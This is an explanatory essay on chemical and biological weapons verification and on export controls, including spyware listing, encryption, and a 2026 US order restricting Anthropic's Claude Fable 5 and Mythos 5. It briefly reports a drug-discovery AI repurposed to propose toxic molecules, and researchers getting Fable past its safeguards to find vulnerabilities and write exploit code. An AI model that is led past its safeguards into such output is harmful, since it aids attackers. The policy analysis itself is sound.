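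A clean inspection record is weak evidence that no company has cheated. Inspectors visit sites that a government has declared, with up to five days' warning, and rarely test anything. A company working secretly for a weapons programme would probably use an undeclared site. In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) said that the industry had always seen routine visits as a way to build confidence rather than detect violations, and that suspected violations called for a challenge inspection.

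The record on confidentiality is better than critics feared in 1997. After eleven years of inspections, ICCA reported no major problems with the OPCW's protection of business information. This is stronger evidence than companies' general praise for the treaty, because they would have had good reason to complain if secrets had leaked. Trapp notes that some companies even opened their plants to train new inspectors. Inspections also give 80 governments a practical reason to know what their chemical companies make.

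### The late American start

The bargain to share the burden of inspections equally broke down almost immediately. The United States issued its reporting rules so late that inspectors could not begin routine visits to its commercial plants until 2000. For three years, European companies, which had many of the plants that made scheduled chemicals, received a large share of the inspections while their American competitors received none. The European companies objected, with some justification, since American industry had been among the strongest advocates of spreading visits widely.

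Congress also gave the United States exceptions that other members did not have. The 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that he considers a threat to national security, and it bars sending samples taken in the country abroad for analysis. American companies had not asked to be excused from the treaty. Their government passed the law late and weakened inspections with these exceptions, and the delay hurt competitors abroad.

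### Stockpiles and secret programmes

The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of declared chemical weapons, which has little to do with inspecting companies. Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes of the most dangerous category. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stocks, in July 2023. Fourteen countries declared 97 former weapons factories, of which 74 were destroyed and 23 converted to peaceful use. Inspectors carried out 3,518 weapons-related inspections up to August 2025, according to an OPCW paper published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

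Those inspectors were watching governments destroy weapons they had declared. Industry visits are meant instead to make it harder to rebuild an arsenal inside civilian plants. No one can say how many governments these visits have discouraged from trying.

Syria shows how much a government can hide from both kinds of inspection. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and inspectors supervised the removal of the weapons it declared. But its declaration was false, and over the next decade Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and six chemical agents. The OPCW's investigators found that Syria's armed forces had kept using chemical weapons. In January 2026 they concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

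Inspectors got much better access in Syria only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The new authorities corrected Syria's declaration again in June, but 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about it were still open at the end of that month, the rights group SNHR reported. More visits to dye plants would not have changed this, because the weapons programme belonged to the state, which also controlled where inspectors could go.

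### The inspection nobody has requested

A treaty member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other country's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country and has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

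The accused country can use managed access here too, and may let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. The country has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival before it must let inspectors inside the perimeter, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. Negotiators wrote many of these protections with military and intelligence sites in mind. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that, during the talks, the United States worried more about protecting those sites than about protecting trade secrets.

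No member has demanded a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Several governments publicly accused Syria for years of breaking its obligations, but none asked for one. A government that demands an inspection may expose its intelligence sources and invites a demand in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser's reputation may suffer and the suspect can claim innocence. Each year without a challenge also makes the first one look more hostile.

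Companies accepted light routine visits partly on the understanding that challenge inspections would deal with suspected cheating. Governments have kept the routine visits light but have never used challenge inspections, which leaves a gap in the arrangement that industry helped design. In October 2026, the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called for members to strengthen and update verification, including at the treaty's next review in 2028. An obvious improvement would be to take samples on more routine visits, though ICCA has long resisted making these visits more intensive.

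### Artificial intelligence and new chemicals

In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described how they had taken software that normally steered their drug research away from toxic molecules and set it to look for them instead. In less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of them, and a proposed structure is still far from a weapon, because someone has to work out how to make the molecule, obtain the ingredients and avoid being fatally poisoned in the process.

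The treaty would ban any such molecule made as a weapon, but the schedules would not include it until members agreed to add it. Members first added chemicals in 2019, when they listed Novichok nerve agents, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. An AI developer also has nothing to declare because it makes no chemicals, and an automated laboratory that carried out the AI's suggestions could work far below any declaration threshold for unscheduled chemicals.

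The OPCW set up a working group on AI under its Scientific Advisory Board in December 2024. By March 2026 the group had published a report, but the board and the Director-General had not yet formally approved it. According to the OPCW, the report covers automated and remote laboratories, the prediction of molecular properties, data reliability, AI governance, and the use of AI in simulation and training. Britain told the treaty's members in November that AI could help with verification but could also change the nature of the threat (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

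The OPCW will find it harder to involve AI developers in this work than governments found it to recruit chemical manufacturers in the 1980s. The manufacturers expected a treaty to regulate their plants whether or not they helped, and they stood to lose export sales if their country didn't join. The convention gives AI developers neither of these reasons to take part.

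## The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

Drug and biotechnology companies never played the part in biological arms control that chemical companies played in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to create them. The American drug industry objected to much of the draft, and in July 2001 the United States rejected it. The US government had stronger reasons of its own for doing so, although companies helped to weaken the draft and critics have often blamed them.

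### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a draft treaty on biological weapons alone, because talks on banning them together with chemical weapons were making no progress. President Nixon renounced the American biological arsenal that November. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty in 1971, and negotiators settled the text within months. They left out a British proposal for UN investigations of alleged attacks. Many governments thought biological weapons had little military value, as Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues recalled in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, an August 2000 article by drug company staff and members of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

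A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, which has never investigated a case. Russia requested an investigation of American-funded laboratories in Ukraine in 2022, and the Council voted the request down. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto an inquiry into its own conduct.

Governments later came to take biological weapons more seriously. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military institute at Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak, and Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War of 1991. In September 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol.

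### What the draft proposed

The draft had reached 253 pages by September 1997, according to Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*. Tucker, a weapons specialist at the Monterey Institute in California, described four main measures:

- annual declarations of the sites best suited to weapons work, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants
- visits to declared sites, either at random or to clear up a doubtful declaration
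- challenge inspections of any site, declared or not, where a member suspected a violation
- field investigations of alleged attacks and suspicious outbreaks of disease.

Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets, and the number of brackets grew as fast as the text. In a draft that the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) attached to one of its reports, one sentence on the first declarations has brackets around the 60-day deadline, the organisation that would receive the declarations and the word "verification".

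The group disagreed over random visits. Britain, most of Europe, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa wanted them. They argued that challenge inspections would be rare and politically difficult, so another check was needed to keep declarations accurate. The United States and Japan replied that a state that cheated would use a secret site, or could fool inspectors at a declared one, while honest companies bore the burden of the visits.

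Governments also disagreed about who should receive the visits. Sweden suggested 50 a year, ten for each of five regional groups. The non-aligned countries wanted visits in proportion to the number of declared sites, which would have sent most visits to the West.

### What an inspector could carry away

Many modern drugs come from living cells that a company has engineered to produce them. These cells contain much of the production process, and a rival who obtained a few could grow as many as it wanted. A spy in a chemical plant might learn a temperature or a catalyst, but would still have to build a process around it.

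Tucker reported that the DNA sequences in the microbe used to make human insulin had been valued at more than $1 billion, though he did not say by whom. Congress likewise stated in a November 1999 law that one bacterial strain could represent a large share of a company's investment and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions. The drug industry also argued that it had more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals because it spent far more on research. That is a fair point, but it applies much more to sampling a live culture than to walking past a closed tank.

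### Why a clean sample proves little

A few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria would make an effective weapon. Tucker pointed out that a state could produce that much in a small fermenter within weeks, so it would not need a stockpile. It could keep a small seed culture, destroy everything else before inspectors arrived and grow more after they left.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a clean sample would then reduce suspicion. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a plant is secretly making a biological agent, and that a guilty plant would do so for four weeks a year. A sample taken without warning on a random day would catch a guilty plant about 8% of the time. If the sample is clean, the inspectors should lower their estimate only from 10% to 9.3%. If evidence lingered long enough for a sample to catch a guilty plant 80% of the time, a clean result would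 lower the estimate to about 2%. With enough notice, a guilty plant might remove all the evidence, and a clean sample would then leave the estimate at 10%.

A positive sample can be ambiguous too, because vaccine makers routinely grow dangerous microbes. A company making a vaccine against botulinum toxin first produces a large quantity of the toxin and neutralises it only late in the process, so finding the toxin would not show what the company meant to do with it.

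These differences help explain why inspection worked out for chemistry but not for biology, although Vaynman and Volpe scored the two technologies alike. In Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, biology requires more access for the same assurance, and each bit of access can harm a company more.

Evidence of weapons production is harder to remove from records than from a fermenter. UN inspectors found that Iraq could not account for 17 tonnes of imported growth medium, which is used to feed bacterial cultures. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. But the Security Council had imposed those inspections on a defeated country, and no government would accept anything so intrusive in a negotiated treaty.

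### The visit to Pfizer

American drug companies had seen foreign arms inspectors at work before the protocol talks began. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open biological sites to one another to settle doubts about whether the old Soviet weapons programme had ended. American and British teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, but their hosts kept them out of the areas they most wanted to see.

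In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The US Army had built a plant there during the Second World War to make anthrax, and Pfizer had later taken it over to make antibiotics. The State Department coordinated the visit and handled it badly, which left the industry warier of international inspections. Pfizer had admitted the Russians as part of an exchange in which Russia was still withholding access. By 1996 the three governments had abandoned the arrangement.

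One badly run visit is weak evidence about how inspections would go under a treaty with detailed rules. But companies could reasonably conclude from it that their own government might not protect them.

### The industry's terms and the scientists' reply

In May 1996 the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the industry's main association, endorsed the convention's aims and said that a protocol could help. In a White Paper quoted by Tucker, it called itself "anxious to be an active participant and full partner" with the government in reducing the threat. But it set conditions:

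- Inspectors should come only after an allegation that someone had broken the treaty.
- Three-quarters of the protocol's governing council should have to vote for the inspection, on the basis of probable cause.
- The site should have the final say on which information was proprietary.
- The inspected country should be able to reject individual inspectors.

PhRMA thought visits to declared sites were unlikely to catch or deter anyone, and would probably cost companies money, expose their secrets and bring them bad publicity. Gillian Woollett, one of its executives, warned that even an unfounded allegation could seriously damage a company's reputation. The association also feared that a hostile state might ask for a visit in order to steal secrets or to retaliate for an inspection of its own territory.

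The FAS supported declarations and challenge inspections too, but it considered visits essential. In the article that the two groups wrote together, Klotz and colleagues state this disagreement briefly and mostly describe what the groups could agree on. Both groups wanted managed access during every inspection, and both wanted American law to let a site's managers, rather than government officials, decide what inspectors could see. Companies would also review declarations about their own plants and comment on proposed inspectors.

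The scientists made large concessions to the industry's worry about secrecy but still could not win its support for visits. Their case was stronger than the industry's. The Soviet Union and Iraq had both hidden weapons work behind civilian production, contrary to the industry's assumption that cheats would avoid legitimate plants. The industry also wanted to rely entirely on challenge inspections, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested. A company making weapons could also have used the final say over proprietary information to hide the evidence.

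The industry's best point was that health regulators already inspected drug plants. A note printed with the joint article cites J. P. Robinson, a British weapons scholar, who thought it would be hard to make banned products secretly in a plant that regulators inspected regularly. If he was right, visits to such plants under the protocol would find little. But the regulators' inspections also showed that companies could admit inspectors without losing their secrets, at least when the inspectors worked for a government the companies trusted.

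### How Washington reached its position

For the first three years of the talks, the United States had no agreed position. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted lighter inspections to protect biodefence work and business secrets, while the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, wanted stricter ones. In September 1997, PhRMA pressed the council's staff to settle on a position. The deadlock ended only in January 1998, when the prospect of war with Iraq over its weapons made American silence at the Geneva talks embarrassing.

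The compromise ruled out random visits, as the industry wanted, but otherwise went against PhRMA's terms. Countries would have to accept a "reasonable number" of visits to clarify their declarations, and a simple majority could approve a challenge inspection. The White House had not consulted PhRMA while drafting the compromise. Tucker contrasted this with the chemical industry's long involvement in its own treaty and warned that an antagonised drug industry could wreck the protocol's chances in the Senate.

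### The rejection of July 2001

The protocol never reached the Senate. On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports that a review by the new Bush administration had found 37 problems with it. Mahley said the inspections had almost no chance of finding anything useful at a site where the treaty was being violated, and that they would put American biodefence programmes and companies' secrets at risk.

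No other country at the session opposed the draft, but most saw no point in continuing without the United States. The delegations could not agree on a report of their work because they were divided over whether it should blame the Americans.

Reporters asked Mahley that day whether drug companies had been behind the decision. He called the suggestion "incorrect", according to USINFO's transcript, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said every agency had judged whether the draft met American security aims at an acceptable cost, and that the cost to the drug industry was one part of that.

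An official in Mahley's position was unlikely to acknowledge lobbyists' influence, so his denial alone is weak evidence, but the record gives it some support. Companies had failed to get several of their terms into the 1998 position, and PhRMA said publicly that it would accept the right kind of protocol. Mahley had also represented the United States under President Clinton, and said he had made the same objections then.

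Secrecy about biodefence probably mattered more. The protocol would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and open them to visits, and the Pentagon and the CIA did not want to disclose some of their work. Six weeks after the rejection, the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed some of that work. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could do it. Officials called the projects defensive and legal. Other governments might have disagreed, since the convention allows work on biological agents only for peaceful or protective purposes.

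American officials also sincerely doubted that inspections could work. Mahley said the United States had held since 1991 that the convention was not verifiable, "and we do not know of a way to make it so". Cultures are easy to destroy and regrow, which is a strong argument for that view. But the US government had done little to test it. The 1999 law that described bacterial strains as so valuable also called for trial inspections at industrial sites, and five years later the executive branch had not carried out the study the law required. European governments concluded that the draft protocol would do more good than harm.

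The three explanations overlap. A 2007 study of the industry's influence concluded that companies' demands for managed access had weakened the proposed inspections, which added to officials' doubts that inspectors would catch violators. The defence agencies wanted similar limits for their own reasons. The United States therefore rejected the protocol partly because of weaknesses it had helped to create.

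The same study put most of the responsibility on the government. It argued that any industry will try to limit regulation and that the government has to decide what the national interest requires. That seems right, since the administration could have accepted the draft over PhRMA's objections and might well have rejected a draft that PhRMA liked. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote in August 2001 that Clinton's team would have "embraced" the protocol. Nobody can test that claim, but the drug industry's position had not changed much between the two presidents. The industry's lack of enthusiasm would have mattered more later, in the Senate, where the chemical industry's support had helped win ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

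### Trial inspections designed by industry experts

Some people from the industry thought the government had given up too soon. In *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, fourteen specialists worked out how to test inspections at American plants. Most of them had long careers in drug and biotechnology companies. Two had been weapons inspectors in Iraq, and another, Will Carpenter, had led the chemical manufacturers' work on the chemical weapons treaty.

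They proposed a five-day visit. The inspectors would study public information about the site beforehand and begin with a tour that included the company's collection of microbial strains. They would then read production records, interview staff and cross-check the answers, looking for anything that made no scientific or commercial sense. If a plant had bought far more growth medium than its products required, for example, the company would have to explain why.

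The experts relied most on documents, which avoids much of the trouble with clean samples. Companies could black out confidential details unrelated to the treaty. The only sample inspectors would take automatically was of the finished product, which a competitor could often buy anyway. The trials would start with simple cases and move to harder ones.

The plan shows that people who knew the industry's secrets thought inspectors could do useful work without exposing those secrets. But it was a design for experiments, so it does not establish that the method would detect cheating. The participants also gave their personal views, and a company's lawyers might have agreed to less than its retired scientists did.

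### The working group since 2022

After 2001 the convention's members went two decades without negotiating on verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. The group works by consensus, so any one of the members (190, by SIPRI's count) can block a result. Members hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025.

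American policy seemed to shift in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted a verification system for the convention based on artificial intelligence. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* noted that the proposal followed more than two decades of American opposition. No quick agreement followed, and the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

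The text under negotiation, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), recommends setting up another working group to develop verification measures, which might or might not be legally binding. The text would not itself create inspections. The new group would consider declarations, on-site checks and ways of investigating alleged violations, much the same subjects as in the 1990s. It would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

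By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, but they can still withdraw that agreement if the report as a whole fails. Iran and Russia raised the most objections in recent sessions. The United States had questions about the words "legally-binding", and exporting and importing countries still disagreed over controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". At the start of December 2026 the group had no agreed result, and its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December.

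Inspections on the old model might also be less effective now than they would have been in 2001. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) judged lists of pathogens and visits to facilities increasingly inadequate as biotechnology and AI advance. A list cannot include an organism that nobody has designed yet, and inspectors have less to see when equipment is smaller.

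Companies have mostly had a peripheral role in these talks. UNODA's programme for the August session included a panel with a speaker from Sartorius, a maker of laboratory and production equipment, representing the industry association BioPhorum. The next morning, speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had 45 minutes to brief diplomats on what their systems could do in biology. Chemical companies had a much larger role in writing the Chemical Weapons Convention.

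The 2025 draft offers companies a more practical role. It encourages governments to try out verification measures "in close cooperation with the relevant industries" and to report what they learn. Participation would be voluntary, and the trials would resemble those Congress called for in 1999.

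## Export-control lists and the speed of change

Many of the governments that could not agree on inspecting biological plants belong to the Australia Group, whose members do agree on which fermenters and microbes their companies need a licence to export. The group is an export-control regime, meaning a set of supplier states that agree which goods and technologies need a licence before export. Export controls reach private developers more directly than most treaties do, because a company must apply to its own government before selling a listed item abroad. But officials can control only what they have described in a list, and for a new technology that can take years.

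### How an item gets onto a list

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* names four main regimes. The Australia Group covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and the machinery for making it. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, large drones and their parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use technology, from lasers to computers. It now has 42 members, including Russia and India but not China or Israel.

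A new entry on the Wassenaar list goes through five steps:

1. A member state proposes it.
2. Technical experts from the member states discuss the wording.
3. The annual meeting, usually in December, adopts the proposals that every member accepts, under a consensus rule.
4. Each government writes the change into its own rules. The British list, for example, prints a W beside entries that come from Wassenaar.
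5. A company checks its product against the national list and applies for a licence, and officials decide by looking at the buyer and the likely use.

Members can also remove items from the list. At the December 2025 meeting, they removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance and updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

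Companies have no seat at the international talks, though they can advise their own governments. They often first see the exact wording at the fourth step, when changing it would mean persuading some forty states to reopen an agreement. The worst result so far concerned software for breaking into computers.

### The intrusion-software dispute

In the early 2010s, journalists and campaigners found that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Britain proposed a control, and Wassenaar's members adopted it in December 2013. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data or make the device run outside instructions. They listed the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it. They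 left the software itself off the list, so the owner of an infected phone does not become an exporter.

The people who defend computers use much of the same technology. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove that the flaw is real. Penetration testers break into a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points.

European Union members applied the new controls from the start of 2015. Israel had adopted them immediately, although it was not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States took longer because officials were unsure which products the wording covered. Their first review had found only a handful of such products, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*.

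On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, published a draft rule in the Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The draft stated that its controls covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Covered items would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS would normally have refused a licence for anything that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, and it could have demanded an applicant's source code.

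BIS then contradicted part of its draft. Randy Wheeler, the official in charge, said on a conference call reported by Threatpost that "vulnerability research is not controlled", but that developing and testing an exploit was. For many researchers these were the same job. American export rules do not apply to published information, so under the draft a researcher could have posted a flaw publicly without a licence but might have needed one to describe it privately to the foreign company that could fix it.

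BIS had asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and more than 300 companies and individuals objected, according to Threatpost's *Unusual Re-Do of US Wassenaar Rules Applauded*. Cisco explained that its security teams worked across borders and that no single country had all the people needed to protect a complex network. Bratus (2015), a Dartmouth computer scientist, wrote that the proposal was vague and overbroad and would directly affect his research. The law firm Wiggin and Dana reported that over a hundred members of Congress asked the White House to intervene. BIS agreed in July to rewrite the draft, and in 2016 the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the control-list entry.

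This time the American delegation included security specialists from outside government, among them Katie Moussouris, who had run Microsoft's programme that paid people for reporting security flaws. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report and fix a vulnerability or to respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the entry on software for operating intrusion tools so that it covered only "command and control", and excluded ordinary software updates.

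BIS's new rule, published in October 2021, took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing. It lets companies export the listed items to most destinations without applying for a licence, unless they have reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without the owner's permission. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that this licence exception depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow set of exports.

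### What earlier consultation would have changed

Earlier consultation would probably have produced the 2017 exemptions in 2013, because they describe everyday practice and anyone who had handled a cyberattack could have pointed out the need for them. The United States might then have had a working rule years sooner.

But part of the trouble was the American draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, noted that Britain had applied the same Wassenaar text without restricting vulnerability reports (EFF, 2015). It also said the draft ignored general exceptions already in Wassenaar. The companies' predictions of harm were therefore a stronger argument against the draft than against the listing.

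American companies benefited considerably from being consulted late. They could object to a specific text, which is easier than warning diplomats about a hypothetical one, and the public comment period let individual researchers object alongside large firms. The companies won the new exemptions and a permissive national rule, and had several more years without the new licence requirement. Their European competitors worked under the original wording until the members changed it.

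Listing spyware for export control requires officials to decide whether to license a sale, but they may still approve it, and no consultation on the listing could have changed that. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export permission of Hacking Team, a spyware company. Israel had the same controls but licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. Some governments have since also tried voluntary rules for buyers and sellers.

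### Why published knowledge escapes the lists

Wassenaar exempts technology and software in the public domain, as well as basic scientific research. American experience with encryption in the 1990s is much of the reason. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only products with short, 40-bit keys, which were easier to break. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, recovered one such key in eight days on borrowed computers.

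Stronger encryption software was already available abroad. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and other people soon copied it overseas. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported arms, then dropped the case in 1996. His supporters had printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not restrict books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version into a computer.

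In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook but needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over the export rules, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that they violated his freedom of speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government freed most published source code from licensing. The court case alone does not explain the change, because software companies had also lobbied hard for it, since foreign rivals could sell strong encryption.

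The same problem arises with open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the parameters of the most capable closed models but exempted published parameters. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

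A government has more opportunity to act before a leading AI model is published than it had with PGP, an encryption program that one programmer could write at home. Training such a model takes a large data centre and a company that officials can find. Once the model's parameters are on thousands of private computers in many countries, a licence requirement has almost no effect.

### Ten times the task length between meetings

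METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate, the tasks AI can complete would become about ten times longer (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) between one December Wassenaar meeting and the next.

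The table applies the same rate to some of the intervals in Wassenaar's history:

| Interval | Length | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period on the 2015 US draft | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| One annual meeting to the next | 12 months | 10 times |
| Gap in annual meetings during the pandemic, 2019–2022 | 3 years | about 1,000 times |
| Listing of intrusion software to its rewriting | 4 years | about 10,000 times |

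The last two figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody can safely assume such a rate will last for years. The one-year figure is better supported. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tested, which would put annual growth between about 8 and 13 times. The measured task lengths were less certain.

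A more basic objection is that tests with checkable answers are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI completes in practice are much shorter than those in tests and have lengthened more slowly. But even if real progress were only threefold a year, a technical description could be out of date before every government adopted it.

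Outdated thresholds can restrict too much as well as too little. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to exceed the American limit on computer exports to some fifty countries, and the government had to raise the limit. If Wassenaar set a threshold at the ability of today's best AI models, the threshold might cover cheap and widely available models within a year or two.

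### Russia's veto and the groups that work around it

The consensus rule became a larger obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia remained a member of Wassenaar while most other members imposed sanctions on it, and it has repeatedly blocked new entries on the control list. Members still agree on smaller changes, such as those of December 2025, and SIPRI found no serious attempt to dismantle the regimes. But a growing number of states are adopting the blocked controls on their own.

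On 8 September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and advanced computing chips to the EU's export-control list. The change took effect on 15 November, about ten weeks later. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) described it as a way around Russia's veto. The Commission could move fast partly because experts had already discussed the entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States, Japan and Britain have also added controls outside the arrangement.

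These smaller groups lose little by leaving Russia out when they control advanced chips, because Russia doesn't supply such chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, was never a member of Wassenaar anyway. Controls by small groups are weaker for software, which companies in many countries can write. Exporters also have to follow several national lists, which may differ, and a buyer can look for a supplier in a country that has not adopted the control.

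### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export law, without any list entry, against two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using two of its models without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, but called the order a misunderstanding.

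The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that such letters are usually secret and often concern sales of chip technology to named customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had previously advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

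Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models.

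Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in saying so, but it named the models, so others can check. The government did not publish its letter or its evidence. If Anthropic was right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get elsewhere, as the encryption rules had done.

The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In his letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government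 on future releases.

The order shows that a government can restrict a new technology within hours when one company controls access to it from its own computers. It also raised the main difficulty of 2015 again, because the disputed technique amounted to asking a model to find and fix flaws in code. In 2015, security companies had two months to explain why defenders need to do that. In 2026, Anthropic could make its case only after shutting down the models, and the explanation and repairs took 18 days.

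### Chips as a chokepoint

Supporters of export controls reply that governments should restrict the physical equipment behind a technology, because equipment changes more slowly, has few suppliers and cannot be copied by downloading it. Advanced AI, for example, depends on specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

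The United States began broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 without waiting for Wassenaar. Nvidia soon designed versions for China that fell just below the limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) partly relaxed them by having the bureau review certain sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

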